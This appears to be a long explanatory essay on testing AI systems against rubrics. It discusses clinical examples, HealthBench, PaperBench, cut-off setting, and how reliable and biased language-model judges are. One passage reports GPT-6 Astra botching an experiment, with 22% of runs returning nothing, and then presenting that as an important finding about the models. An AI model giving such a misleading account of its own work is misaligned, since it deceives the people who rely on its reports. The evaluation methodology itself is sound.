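| Tells her to stop the ibuprofen | +6 | Yes | 6 |
| Asks about blood thinners | +4 | Yes | 4 |
| Uses words she will understand | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Recommends a stomach remedy instead of seeing a doctor | −8 | No | 0 |

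The score is the number of points earned divided by the most an answer could earn:

score = Σ wᵢmᵢ / (sum of the positive wᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and mᵢ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Here the score is 20/30, or 67%. If the doctors had set the cut-off at 60%, the answer would pass, even though a patient who followed it might go on bleeding for weeks.

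A weighted average lets strengths offset a fault. The doctors could give same-day care more weight, but that criterion would need more than 13 points for this answer to score below 60%. It is simpler to make the criterion *critical*, so that missing it fails the answer whatever the total. Examiners call scoring by averages *compensatory* and scoring in which every requirement must be met *conjunctive*.

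Both conjunctive and compensatory scoring are in use. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a test of Chinese medical models with 30 criteria for each of 2,500 cases, describes its own scoring as conjunctive and that of OpenAI's HealthBench as compensatory. *InclusionMed* (2026) includes a set of 22 computing tasks from medical research in which a run succeeds only if it passes both a program's checks and a rubric. Each critical criterion, though, gives the grader another chance to fail a good answer by mistake. If a grader wrongly marks a critical criterion as missed 2% of the time, and an answer has to meet ten of them, about 18% of faultless answers will fail.

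The doctors wrote this rubric for a single question. A general rubric would apply the same criteria to every answer, such as "gives safe advice" and "is complete". It takes little work to write, and a clinic could keep using it after release, when patients ask questions nobody has written criteria for. But to decide whether the advice is safe, a grader must already know what black stools might mean. A specific rubric includes that knowledge, so the grader needs less expertise, but an expert has to write criteria for every test question.

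### HealthBench and PaperBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is the best-known example of specific rubrics at scale. It consists of 5,000 health conversations, most of them written by language models. *ClinConsensus* counts 48,562 criteria in HealthBench's rubrics, with a median of 11 per conversation. The 262 physicians who wrote them came from 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes each rubric item as a criterion, a positive or negative point value, and a mark for whether the answer met the criterion. Points range from −10 to +10, so no weight on that scale would have made the dangerous answer in the example above fail at a cut-off of 60%.

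A language model, GPT-4.1, does the grading. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as much as doctors agreed with each other. This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 could replace a doctor in grading these criteria, but it does not show that the grades are correct, since the doctors disagree among themselves.

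HealthBench reports an average score, which is not a failure rate. If one model scores 80% on every conversation and another scores 100% on half of them and 60% on the rest, their averages are equal, but with a cut-off of 70% for each answer, the first never fails and the second fails half the time. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* finds a similar problem in real results. Leading models doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower, and they remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. For an acceptance test, the clinic should apply the cut-off to each answer and count the failures.

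OpenAI followed HealthBench in 2026 with HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases in which clinicians consult a model about their work. Physicians again wrote a rubric for each case. In about a third of the cases, physicians were trying to make the model fail (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026). The score is adjusted for length. Without this adjustment, a long answer can gain points just by covering more of the rubric's criteria, as long as few of them carry negative points.

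*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), another OpenAI benchmark, applies rubrics to work that takes days. An AI agent has to reproduce the results of a machine-learning paper, writing all the code itself. The researchers chose 20 papers from a 2024 conference and wrote each rubric with one of the paper's authors, which took several weeks per paper. The rubrics contain 8,316 separately graded criteria, or about 416 per paper. The agents never see the rubrics, which testers have to hold out along with other test material so that agents cannot tailor their work to the wording.

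The criteria form a tree. The whole replication is at the top, the paper's main contributions are below it, and requirements that an expert could check in under 15 minutes are at the bottom. The grader marks only the bottom requirements as met or not met, and each item above them gets the weighted average of the items directly beneath it. A requirement's share of the final score is therefore its own weight multiplied by the weight of every item above it. If a contribution has half the total weight and a requirement directly beneath it has a fifth of the contribution's weight, the requirement is worth a tenth of the final score. The rubric's writers only have to weigh each item against its neighbours, which is easier than ranking 400 requirements at once. But a requirement several levels down can end up with almost no weight even if nobody intended that.

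Some criteria concern whether the agent wrote the right code, others whether the code ran, and others whether the results matched the paper. An agent can therefore earn points without reproducing any results. Starace and colleagues included this partial credit so that the benchmark would register gradual progress, which is sensible for research but makes the score awkward to use for acceptance testing. The best agent in their main experiment, built on the now old model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%, which does not mean that it replicated one paper in five.

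Grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues had the model o3-mini do it for about $66 per paper. On five attempts that people had also graded, o3-mini agreed with the human graders on 83% of the criteria, compared with 48% for random marking. The researchers treated the human grades as correct, so any human mistake counts against the model. The error in a whole paper's score may be smaller than the error on single criteria, because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel in an average, but they do not cancel when one criterion can fail the whole submission.

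### Where the cut-off comes from

The 60% cut-off in the clinic example was arbitrary. Boards that license doctors and other professionals have to justify their cut-offs, and many use a method that the psychometrician William Angoff described in 1971. Each member of a panel of experts imagines a candidate who is only just competent and estimates the probability that this person would answer each question correctly. Each expert then adds up their estimates, and the average of these totals is the passing score.

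On the clinic's rubric, a panel member might expect a barely competent doctor to recommend same-day care 95% of the time, explain the bleeding 90%, stop the ibuprofen 80%, ask about blood thinners 40% and use plain words 70%. The same doctor might wrongly recommend a stomach remedy 5% of the time. Multiplying each probability by its points and adding the results gives 24.1 out of 30, so the cut-off would be about 80%, and the assistant's answer would now fail.

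This cut-off works for an average over a long exam but is harsh for a single answer. If the six probabilities are independent, the imagined doctor would score below 80% on about 30% of attempts at this question. A clinic that applied the cut-off to every answer and allowed a 5% failure rate would therefore reject the doctor used to define the standard. The panel could instead estimate how often a barely competent doctor gives an answer that a senior colleague would have to correct, and base the limit on that estimate.

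The method also relies on the panel's experience of weak human candidates. A language model can match a strong doctor on most criteria and still miss something that hardly any doctor would, and a total score calibrated on people would not reveal the error. Critical criteria protect against such errors better than a higher cut-off does.

Testers can have real people do the same tasks instead of imagining a candidate. For HealthBench Professional, physicians in the relevant specialty wrote answers with unlimited time and web access. Hicks and colleagues report that the best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, outscored them. On the original HealthBench, according to The Decoder, physicians working alone scored below the models of September 2024, and by April 2025 they could no longer improve the newest models' answers by editing them. If the rubric measured physicians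 and models fairly, these results would satisfy a rule that a system must do at least as well as a physician. But a physician who writes three correct sentences to a colleague may lose points for omitting what she thought too obvious to mention. HealthBench Professional adjusts for length, which makes its comparison more convincing than the original HealthBench's.

A perfect score is the wrong cut-off for PaperBench. Starace and colleagues had people with or studying for doctorates in machine learning try to replicate some of the papers. On three of them, the best of three human attempts reached 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's model o1. Starace and colleagues do not expect even the original authors' code to score 100%, because it is often incomplete or contains bugs, so a cut-off of 100% might reject it. A cut-off at the human score would accept work that misses more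 than half of the weighted requirements.

Another approach is to compare finished work directly, without a list of criteria. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and video, and people judge each result against one that a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared, and Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, since superseded. The automation rate is close to what an acceptance test needs, because subtracting it from one gives a failure rate, where failure means work worse than the professional's.

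### An employer's standard

The research group Epoch AI set an absolute standard, the quality it expects from its own employees. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its daily work, in areas such as graphic design, data tools and research planning. Each model had roughly the information a new hire would get, its own workspace, and one attempt per task without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the rubric items on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

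Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) argue in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected any of these pieces of work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. They also suspect that the models earned their points on the easier items. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented this as an important finding about the models. Such a mistake can lower an average score only slightly, but it would have misled readers of the published result.

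In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 about 82%. But two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. The same work can be good enough for one role and not for another, so whoever writes the standard has to specify which role the system will fill.

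The result is persuasive about these tasks but weaker about Epoch's work in general. Even if the 11 tasks from October were a random draw, failing all of them would only show, with 95% confidence, that a model succeeds on fewer than 24% of such tasks. They were not random, because Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart in one try most of the time. If tasks are removed as models master them, models will tend to fail all the tasks that remain. This suits a benchmark meant to find the limits of current models, but the clinic needs test questions in the proportions that patients ask them, including the easy ones.

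### When every criterion must pass

A clinic may want a separate limit for each serious fault, such as missed emergencies, wrong doses and leaked personal details. Suppose it has ten such criteria, tests each one at the 5% level, and clears the assistant only if it passes all ten. People used to correcting for multiple tests may expect the risk of false acceptance to grow with the number of criteria. It does not. If the assistant's true rate is too high on even one criterion, it can be cleared only by passing that criterion's test, and so

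P(passes all ten) ≤ P(passes the test it should fail) ≤ 5%.

The inequality holds no matter how the criteria are related, so the clinic needs no correction. It would need one if passing any one test were enough. In that case, an assistant exactly at the limit on all ten criteria would have up to a 40% chance of acceptance if the tests were independent.

Requiring a system to pass every test makes good systems more likely to be rejected. If an assistant has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, its chance of passing all of them is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. To raise the overall chance to 90%, each test needs a power of about 99%. When the same answers tend to fail several criteria, the test results are correlated and the overall chance is usually higher than 35%, though it can never exceed the 90% chance of passing a single test.

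Larger samples fix this with moderate extra work, because graders can check the same answers against all ten criteria. The table assumes a 5% limit on each criterion, a system with a true failure rate of 1% on each, and independent failures.

| Answers tested | Failures allowed per criterion | Chance of passing one criterion | Chance of passing all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 0.3% |
| 153 | 3 | 93% | 49% |
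| 234 | 6 | 99% | 91% |

A strict rule applied to a small sample will reject nearly every system, good or bad. Testers may then feel pressure to relax the rule when the problem was that the sample was too small.

An assistant that passes all ten tests could still get something wrong in nearly 50% of its answers, because each test shows only that one particular fault occurs in fewer than 5% of answers, and different answers may have different faults. A clinic that cares about how likely a patient is to get a bad answer of any kind should count an answer as failed if it misses any critical criterion, and run a single test on the number of failures. It can then set tighter limits for the few worst faults.

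### Does the rubric measure what matters?

The main objection to rubrics is that people tend to include the criteria that are easiest to write. A doctor can write "mentions blood thinners" in seconds, but would struggle to write a criterion for whether an answer puts the right thing first or leaves a frightened patient calm enough to act. An assistant could therefore meet every criterion and still give answers that no good doctor would send. Rubrics may thus lack what psychologists call *construct validity*, which means that a test measures what it is meant to measure.

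In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Of the articles that defined what they were measuring, almost half used a disputed definition, such as one for "harmlessness". Four in five benchmarks scored at least some answers by exact match with a key, the simplest grading method.

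The review covers few rubrics of the kind described here, because its coverage ends before HealthBench and PaperBench and it excludes work that companies publish without peer review. Its recommendations still apply to these rubrics. They include defining what is being measured, testing its parts separately, sampling representative tasks, and analysing errors to see whether models fail for the reason the test is meant to detect. For example, error analysis can show that a model lost points for formatting even though its medical answer was correct.

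PaperBench shows that a cheaper way of grading can be a poor substitute for the full one. Its cheaper version grades only whether the agent wrote suitable code, without running it, which cuts the cost of grading by about 85%. With the same set-up, the model o1 scored 43.4% on this version and 24.4% on the full one. Across papers, o1's two scores had a correlation of only 0.48, so the cheaper version's score accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the full score. Starace and colleagues call the cheaper version a noisy preliminary indication, and it would be a poor basis for accepting an agent that has to deliver results.

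The objection can be answered by testing validity itself, as the comparison that exposes the problem suggests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out the classical requirements that measures of the same ability should agree with one another and agree less with measures of other abilities. Epoch's results raise doubts about the first requirement. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level at the top of its index of benchmark scores but 17 points apart on its work tasks, so the index and the tasks are not measuring quite the same thing.

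A clinic's claim is narrower than that of a benchmark for "medical reasoning", and the clinic can check it directly. Doctors who have never seen the rubric could read a random sample of the answers that passed it and mark any they would refuse to send. If they would send all 59 answers in a sample, the 59-case rule puts the share of passing answers they would refuse below 5%. If they refuse several, their reasons are the missing criteria, and the clinic has to add these and then draw new test questions. The objection is therefore serious for any rubric that nobody has checked this way, but it does not show that rubrics cannot work. The check still assumes that the doctors agree about what they would send.

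### When experts disagree

Graders sometimes disagree. Suppose two doctors each read 200 of the assistant's answers. Both reject the same 3, and only one doctor rejects each of 16 others, so they agree on 92% of the answers. If an answer fails only when both doctors reject it, the failure rate in the sample is 1.5%, and the assistant passes a test with a 5% limit. If one rejection is enough, the rate is 9.5% and the assistant fails. Testing 20,000 answers would estimate both rates more precisely but would not close the gap between them.

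Disagreement between doctors also limits how accurate an automatic grader can be shown to be. If two doctors agree on 80% of criteria, and they make mistakes independently and equally often, then each is right about 89% of the time. A grader that made no mistakes would match either doctor on only about 89% of criteria, and a test against that doctor's marks would count the other 11% as the grader's errors.

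The cause of a disagreement determines how much of it a better rubric could remove. If one doctor overlooked a sentence, a third reader will usually settle it, as the majority of three readers did for the IDx-DR photographs. If a criterion is vague, its writers can make it more precise. But two careful doctors may also differ over how much risk justifies sending a patient to hospital at night, and a third opinion then only shows which view is more common. The HealthBench data do not separate these causes. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) notes that 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders, so most disagreements have no majority. No doctor graded the same case twice, so nobody can tell whether two doctors have a lasting difference of opinion or one of them would have graded the case differently the next day.

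When a disagreement is about values, the clinic has to decide whose judgement counts, because a rubric can't settle that. The clinic should include its rule for split verdicts in the acceptance criterion, along with the cut-off and the limit.

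## How reliable are language models as judges?

Doctors cannot read every answer a clinic's assistant gives, and a test with a tight limit needs many answers. Testers therefore often have another language model, called a *judge*, apply the rubric. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) traces the practice to MT-Bench, a 2023 study of chatbots. Whether a judge can stand in for a doctor depends on how often it makes mistakes and whether it makes them on the same questions as the assistant.

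### From prompt to verdict

For the woman with black stools, the judge's prompt would contain her question, the assistant's answer, a criterion such as "tells her to get medical care the same day", and the verdicts the judge may return. One prompt in *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark for judges, reads "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only", followed by the statement. Other prompts require a score from 1 to 5, or reasons as well as a verdict. A program then reads the verdict and adds it to the count.

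Testers can also give the judge a reference answer written by an expert. The judge then only has to compare two texts, which is easier, but it may mistake a good answer for a wrong one if it differs from the reference.

In the other common format, the judge chooses the better of two answers to the same question. Testers then don't have to define a standard, but the better answer may still be dangerous. An acceptance test therefore has to grade each answer separately, unless it compares each one with an answer that experts already consider just good enough. Much of the research on judges uses pairs, so only some of its findings apply directly to acceptance testing.

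### Agreement, kappa and J

Suppose doctors label 1,000 of the assistant's answers and find 50 of them unacceptable. A judge that passes every answer agrees with the doctors 95% of the time but finds none of the 50 unacceptable ones.

Two other rates expose this judge. *Judge sensitivity* is the share of truly unacceptable outputs that the judge flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags. The difference between them is *Youden's J*:

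J = judge sensitivity − false-alarm rate.

A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that passes everything has a J of 0 − 0 = 0, and one that flags everything has a J of 1 − 1 = 0.

*Cohen's kappa* is a more common measure, which corrects raw agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each kept its own proportion of passes and failures but assigned them at random. It is 95% for the judge that passes everything, so kappa is 0 too. But kappa also depends on how common failures are. The table shows a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

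| Share of outputs that fail | Raw agreement | Kappa | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 94.8% | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| 1% | 95.0% | 0.25 | 0.85 |

The judge is equally good in all three rows, so a clinic comparing published kappas needs to know how many failures each labelled set contained.

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on human preferences from MT-Bench and found that agreement of about 85% corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can explain only part of it. With three equally common labels (first answer better, second better, tie), 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Their agreement figure also leaves out the pairs that people called ties, which probably accounts for much of the rest of the gap and can likewise make a judge look more reliable than it is.

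Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that testers should select judges by J. If a system's true failure rate is p, the share of its outputs that the judge flags is

judge sensitivity × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p) = false-alarm rate + J × p.

When the same judge grades two systems, its false-alarm rate cancels out of the comparison, and the measured difference in failure rates is the true difference multiplied by J. With a J of 0.6, systems that fail 5% and 10% of the time appear to be three percentage points apart instead of five.

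In one example from Collot and colleagues, two judges grade 1,000 outputs, of which 83 are violations. Judge A finds 63 of them and raises 133 false alarms, while judge B finds 47 and raises 69. B agrees with the labels more often (89.5% against 84.7%), but A is better at telling systems apart and has the higher J (0.61 against 0.49), which is the share of violations caught minus the share of acceptable outputs wrongly flagged. They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. In 75% of these, selecting by J picked the judge that ranked systems best, compared with 68% for raw agreement.

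The argument is convincing when the goal is to rank systems. But an acceptance test compares one system with a fixed limit, so the judge's false-alarm rate does not cancel out as it does in a comparison between systems. Judge A would report a failure rate of about 14.5% for a flawless system and judge B about 7.5%, so no system could pass a 5% limit with either judge unless the testers corrected for the judge's errors. The argument also assumes that a judge has the same error rates for every system it grades, and some known biases violate that assumption.

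### What sways a judge

When a judge chooses between two answers, their order can decide the result. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so a fair judge would pick each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.2 percentage points of that, but Qwen 3 8B was off by 19.2 points, picking one position about 69% of the time. Qwen 3 8B was also among the most repeatable judges, so running the same comparison again would not have revealed the problem.

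Even the direction of this bias can change between tasks. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the older model GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. *BayesJudge* (2026) had the same model compare summaries. In 329 comparisons, it did not choose the same summary after the order was swapped, and in 273 of those it chose whichever summary came second. Testers therefore cannot measure the bias on one task and subtract it on another. They can run both orders and count reversals as ties, but this may leave few comparisons with a winner. In a test of four older model families, *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed. Grading each answer separately avoids the problem, although *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports a similar bias from the order in which a rubric lists its possible scores.

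The evidence on whether judges favour longer answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, below 0.011 for every judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank one another's answers. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better out of eight. But longer answers may actually be better, so neither figure isolates the effect of length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) comes closer to isolating it by adding filler to answers. On a scale where zero means no preference, three judges favoured the padded version by 0.24 to 0.44, while Claude slightly favoured the original (−0.12). A clinic can run the same check by padding some of its own failed answers and seeing whether they start to pass.

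Judges may also favour their own model's output. Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each judge gave its own model's answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it. All eight judges ranked their own model's answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The judges did not know which model had written which answer, and the effect shrank slightly when they were told, so they were probably responding to style or content. The study cannot show that the other seven judges were right, because doctors have not finished grading the answers.

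Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this bias using criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas". When an output broke a criterion, a judge could be more than 50% more likely to pass it if the judge's own model had written it. The same relative increase adds more errors when the judge is weaker. With a 50% increase, a judge that misses 10% of other systems' failures would miss 15% of its own model's, and one that misses 40% would miss 60%.

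Some researchers doubt that this is favouritism. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference across ten judges after controlling for output quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model tends to fail on questions that are hard for it, and may judge answers to those questions unreliably, whoever wrote them. Pombal and colleagues report that the effect they found persists when they control for difficulty. On either account, a judge may miss more failures in its own model's output during an acceptance test, so the clinic should at least choose a judge that is not the model behind its assistant.

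Judges' verdicts also depend on how the prompt is worded. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 judges pairs of instructions with the same meaning, and repeated identical instructions to measure randomness. Beyond that randomness, rewording lowered agreement by 5.7 points for yes-or-no questions about facts and by 18.1 points for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. This favours rubrics with yes-or-no criteria over rating scales, though the two tasks differ in content as well as format.

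Judges can also overlook wording that does matter. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria without changing the answers, so every verdict should have flipped. Only 16.8% did in one set of pairs and 32.2% in another. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may not have been true opposites, but poor reversals would have to be very common to explain such low figures. A clinic can run the same test on its own rubric by having its doctors reverse a few dozen criteria by hand.

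### Most alarms about rare failures are false

Suppose that 0.1% of the assistant's answers are unacceptable, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Its J is 0.94, which is excellent. This is what it would do with 100,000 answers, on average:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
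| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flags, or about 9%, are real failures. The judge flags 1.1% of all answers, eleven times the true failure rate. If the clinic's limit were 0.5% and it counted every flag as a failure, it would reject an assistant whose true failure rate is a fifth of that limit.

Selecting the judge by J can make this worse. A more cautious judge, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, has a lower J (0.80), but it would raise 80 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so 44% of its flags would be real. J weights the two error rates equally, but the number of false alarms also depends on how many acceptable outputs there are.

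Doctors could read the 1,094 flagged answers and dismiss the false alarms, which is far less work than reading all 100,000. But they would still miss the five failures the judge passed. To find out how many such failures there are, they would have to read a very large sample of the answers that passed.

### MagicSchool's false alarms

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools and uses judges, which it calls evaluators, to look for particular failures such as factual errors or a careless response to a student in distress. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) report in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* that the evaluators flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations over six months, and that a second model did not confirm 94% of those failures. After a vendor upgraded the model behind one evaluator, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the outputs had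 not become worse. An acceptance criterion therefore has to fix the version of the judge as well as that of the system.

The team revised 21 evaluators in three ways. It ran many of the judges up to five times on each output and raised an alarm only if every run failed the output. It chose the best judge model for each evaluator. It also rewrote most of the rubrics so that only clear and serious failures counted. For example, the old rubric for flattery could fail a response for three phrases of praise close together, even if the response also corrected the student's work. The new one fails a response only if the praise crowds out the teaching.

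The team compared the old and new evaluators on 2,482 synthetic cases. The old ones raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 (0.6%) were real failures. The new ones raised 88 flags, of which 43 (49%) were real. Some of the improvement may not be genuine, because the team had tuned the evaluators on the same cases, and it checked the old flags partly with fixed rules but read all the new ones by hand. False alarms fell by 99%, which is too much for these flaws to explain, but the share of flags that are real could easily differ from 49% on new cases.

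An evaluator can also avoid false alarms by flagging nothing. To check for this, the team planted 570 responses with egregious failures, between 12 and 79 for each evaluator. The new evaluators caught all of them. Before the changes, the weakest evaluator had caught 73%.

Planted failures are good for exposing a bad judge, but catching them all is weaker evidence that a judge is good. The team rejected one candidate rubric because it passed a reply that ignored a student's obvious distress. For the evaluator with only 12 cases, the result is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 73.5%, even on such blatant failures. The team also dropped borderline cases and cases where its human reviewers and judges disagreed, which removed many of the failures a judge would probably miss.

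Natural failures are often subtler than planted ones. If a quarter of natural failures were blatant, and a judge caught all of those but only 60% of the rest, its sensitivity would be 70%, even though it would still catch 100% of the planted cases. The new rubrics may well have lowered sensitivity to moderate failures, since several of them require the judge to pass anything that is a matter of judgement. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not measure this. They use the flags to decide which cases analysts should read first, so they can tolerate some missed failures, but in an acceptance test every missed failure would make the system look better than it is.

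### When the judge shares the system's mistakes

Judges make large tests affordable, and they are consistent. When Norman and colleagues repeated the same comparisons with the models' randomness set to zero, average reliability on MT-Bench was 0.94. Human graders often disagree with each other. Awuni and colleagues had three researchers label pairs of answers, then excluded one researcher under quality criteria set in advance. The other two agreed on 66.5% of the pairs, a kappa of 0.48, which is about what good judges achieved against human labels on MT-Bench. This comparison is rough because the data sets differ, but it fits the finding that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors on HealthBench about as well as the doctors agreed with each other. On some tasks, then, a judge probably grades about as well as an additional person would.

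However, a doctor's grading mistakes usually have little to do with the assistant's mistakes, whereas a model used as a judge may have learned from much the same text as the assistant. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Using one model's answers as the key for grading the others overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same provider as the judge, because the judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

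Suppose the clinic's assistant gets 10% of its answers wrong, and the judge misses half of those errors because it makes the same ones. If it raises no false alarms, the judge will report a failure rate of 5%. The same judge might catch 90% of the failures of an assistant with different weaknesses. Sensitivity and J therefore depend on the system being judged as well as the judge, so the clinic cannot rely on values measured with another system.

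This problem should be smaller when doctors have written a specific rubric or a reference answer. A judge that classifies black stools as harmless can still check whether an answer tells the patient to get care the same day. The models in the study by Kim and colleagues had neither. Their result is most worrying for general criteria such as "gives accurate advice", which require the judge to supply the medical knowledge.

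### What a panel of judges can fix

Testers often use several judges and take a majority vote. If three judges were each right 92% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right 98% of the time. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) took a majority vote of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were individually right 91% to 93% of the time at picking the better of two responses. The majority was right 93.3% of the time. On a second set of pairs, about safety, the majority was right 68% of the time, less than the judges' average of 71%.

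The gain was small because the judges tended to be wrong about the same pairs, with an average correlation of 0.56 between their errors. The design effect applies here as it does to repeated outputs for one prompt, so these three judges provide only about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Hossain and colleagues found that ten weaker judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, found that 21 combinations of models and prompts were equivalent to about 2.6.

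Panels are still useful because a vote can cancel mistakes peculiar to one judge. The panel in *SynthAVE* was more accurate than any of its members. Pombal and colleagues found that a committee of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. MagicSchool's repeated runs of a single model help less because they cancel only the randomness in its verdicts. MagicSchool also counts an output as a failure only if every run fails it, which makes real failures easier to miss.

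Voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the panel makes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. Adding a different kind of judge may not help much, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised grading models make correlated errors. Diversity can also reduce accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. If a clinic already has a few good judges from different companies, it will usually learn more by paying doctors to label a few hundred of its own assistant's answers than by adding another judge,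 because the labels can reveal a mistake that the assistant and all of its judges share.

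## Can a test stay valid when the judge makes mistakes?

Suppose the clinic's doctors label a few hundred answers and the judge grades the same ones. The clinic can use this *calibration set* to estimate the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, then correct the judge's verdicts on thousands of other answers. This correction can work when the limit on the failure rate is around 10%. When the limit is 0.1%, it fails with any ordinary judge, and people have to read the answers that the judge flags.

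### From flagged share to failure rate

Let p be the system's failure rate, s the judge's sensitivity and f its false-alarm rate. As in the comparison of judges by J, the judge flags a share m = s·p + f·(1 − p) of all outputs. Solving for p gives

p = (m − f) / (s − f).

If a judge flags 90% of bad outputs and 5% of good ones, and it flags 13.5% of all outputs, the failure rate is (13.5 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 10%. The denominator is the judge's sensitivity minus its false-alarm rate, which is called Youden's J.

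The formula comes from epidemiology. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is when the test makes mistakes, and gave the adjustment. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. With a sensitivity of 94.1% and a false-alarm rate of 3.1%, the corrected estimate is 2.4%, so more than half of the positive results were probably false alarms.

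The standard error of that estimate is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself. The formula for the variance explains why:

Var(p) ≈ [m(1 − m)/n + p²·s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/n₀] / J².

Here n is the number of outputs that only the judge grades, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of unacceptable and acceptable outputs in the calibration set. In the HIV example, about 80% of the variance comes from the false-alarm rate, because the study that measured it included only 32 people without HIV. A clinic would have the same problem. It can have the judge grade as many answers as it likes, which makes the first term almost zero, and the second term is small when failures are rare because it contains p². But the third term stays large unless the doctors label many acceptable answers. A weaker judge has a smaller J, and halving J quadruples the variance.

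The corrected estimate can be negative. If the calibration set gives a false-alarm rate of 5% and the judge flags only 4.5% of a flawless system's outputs, the formula gives a failure rate of −0.6%. A result slightly below zero may be due to chance, but one far below zero means the judge's error rates in the calibration set don't apply to the system under test.

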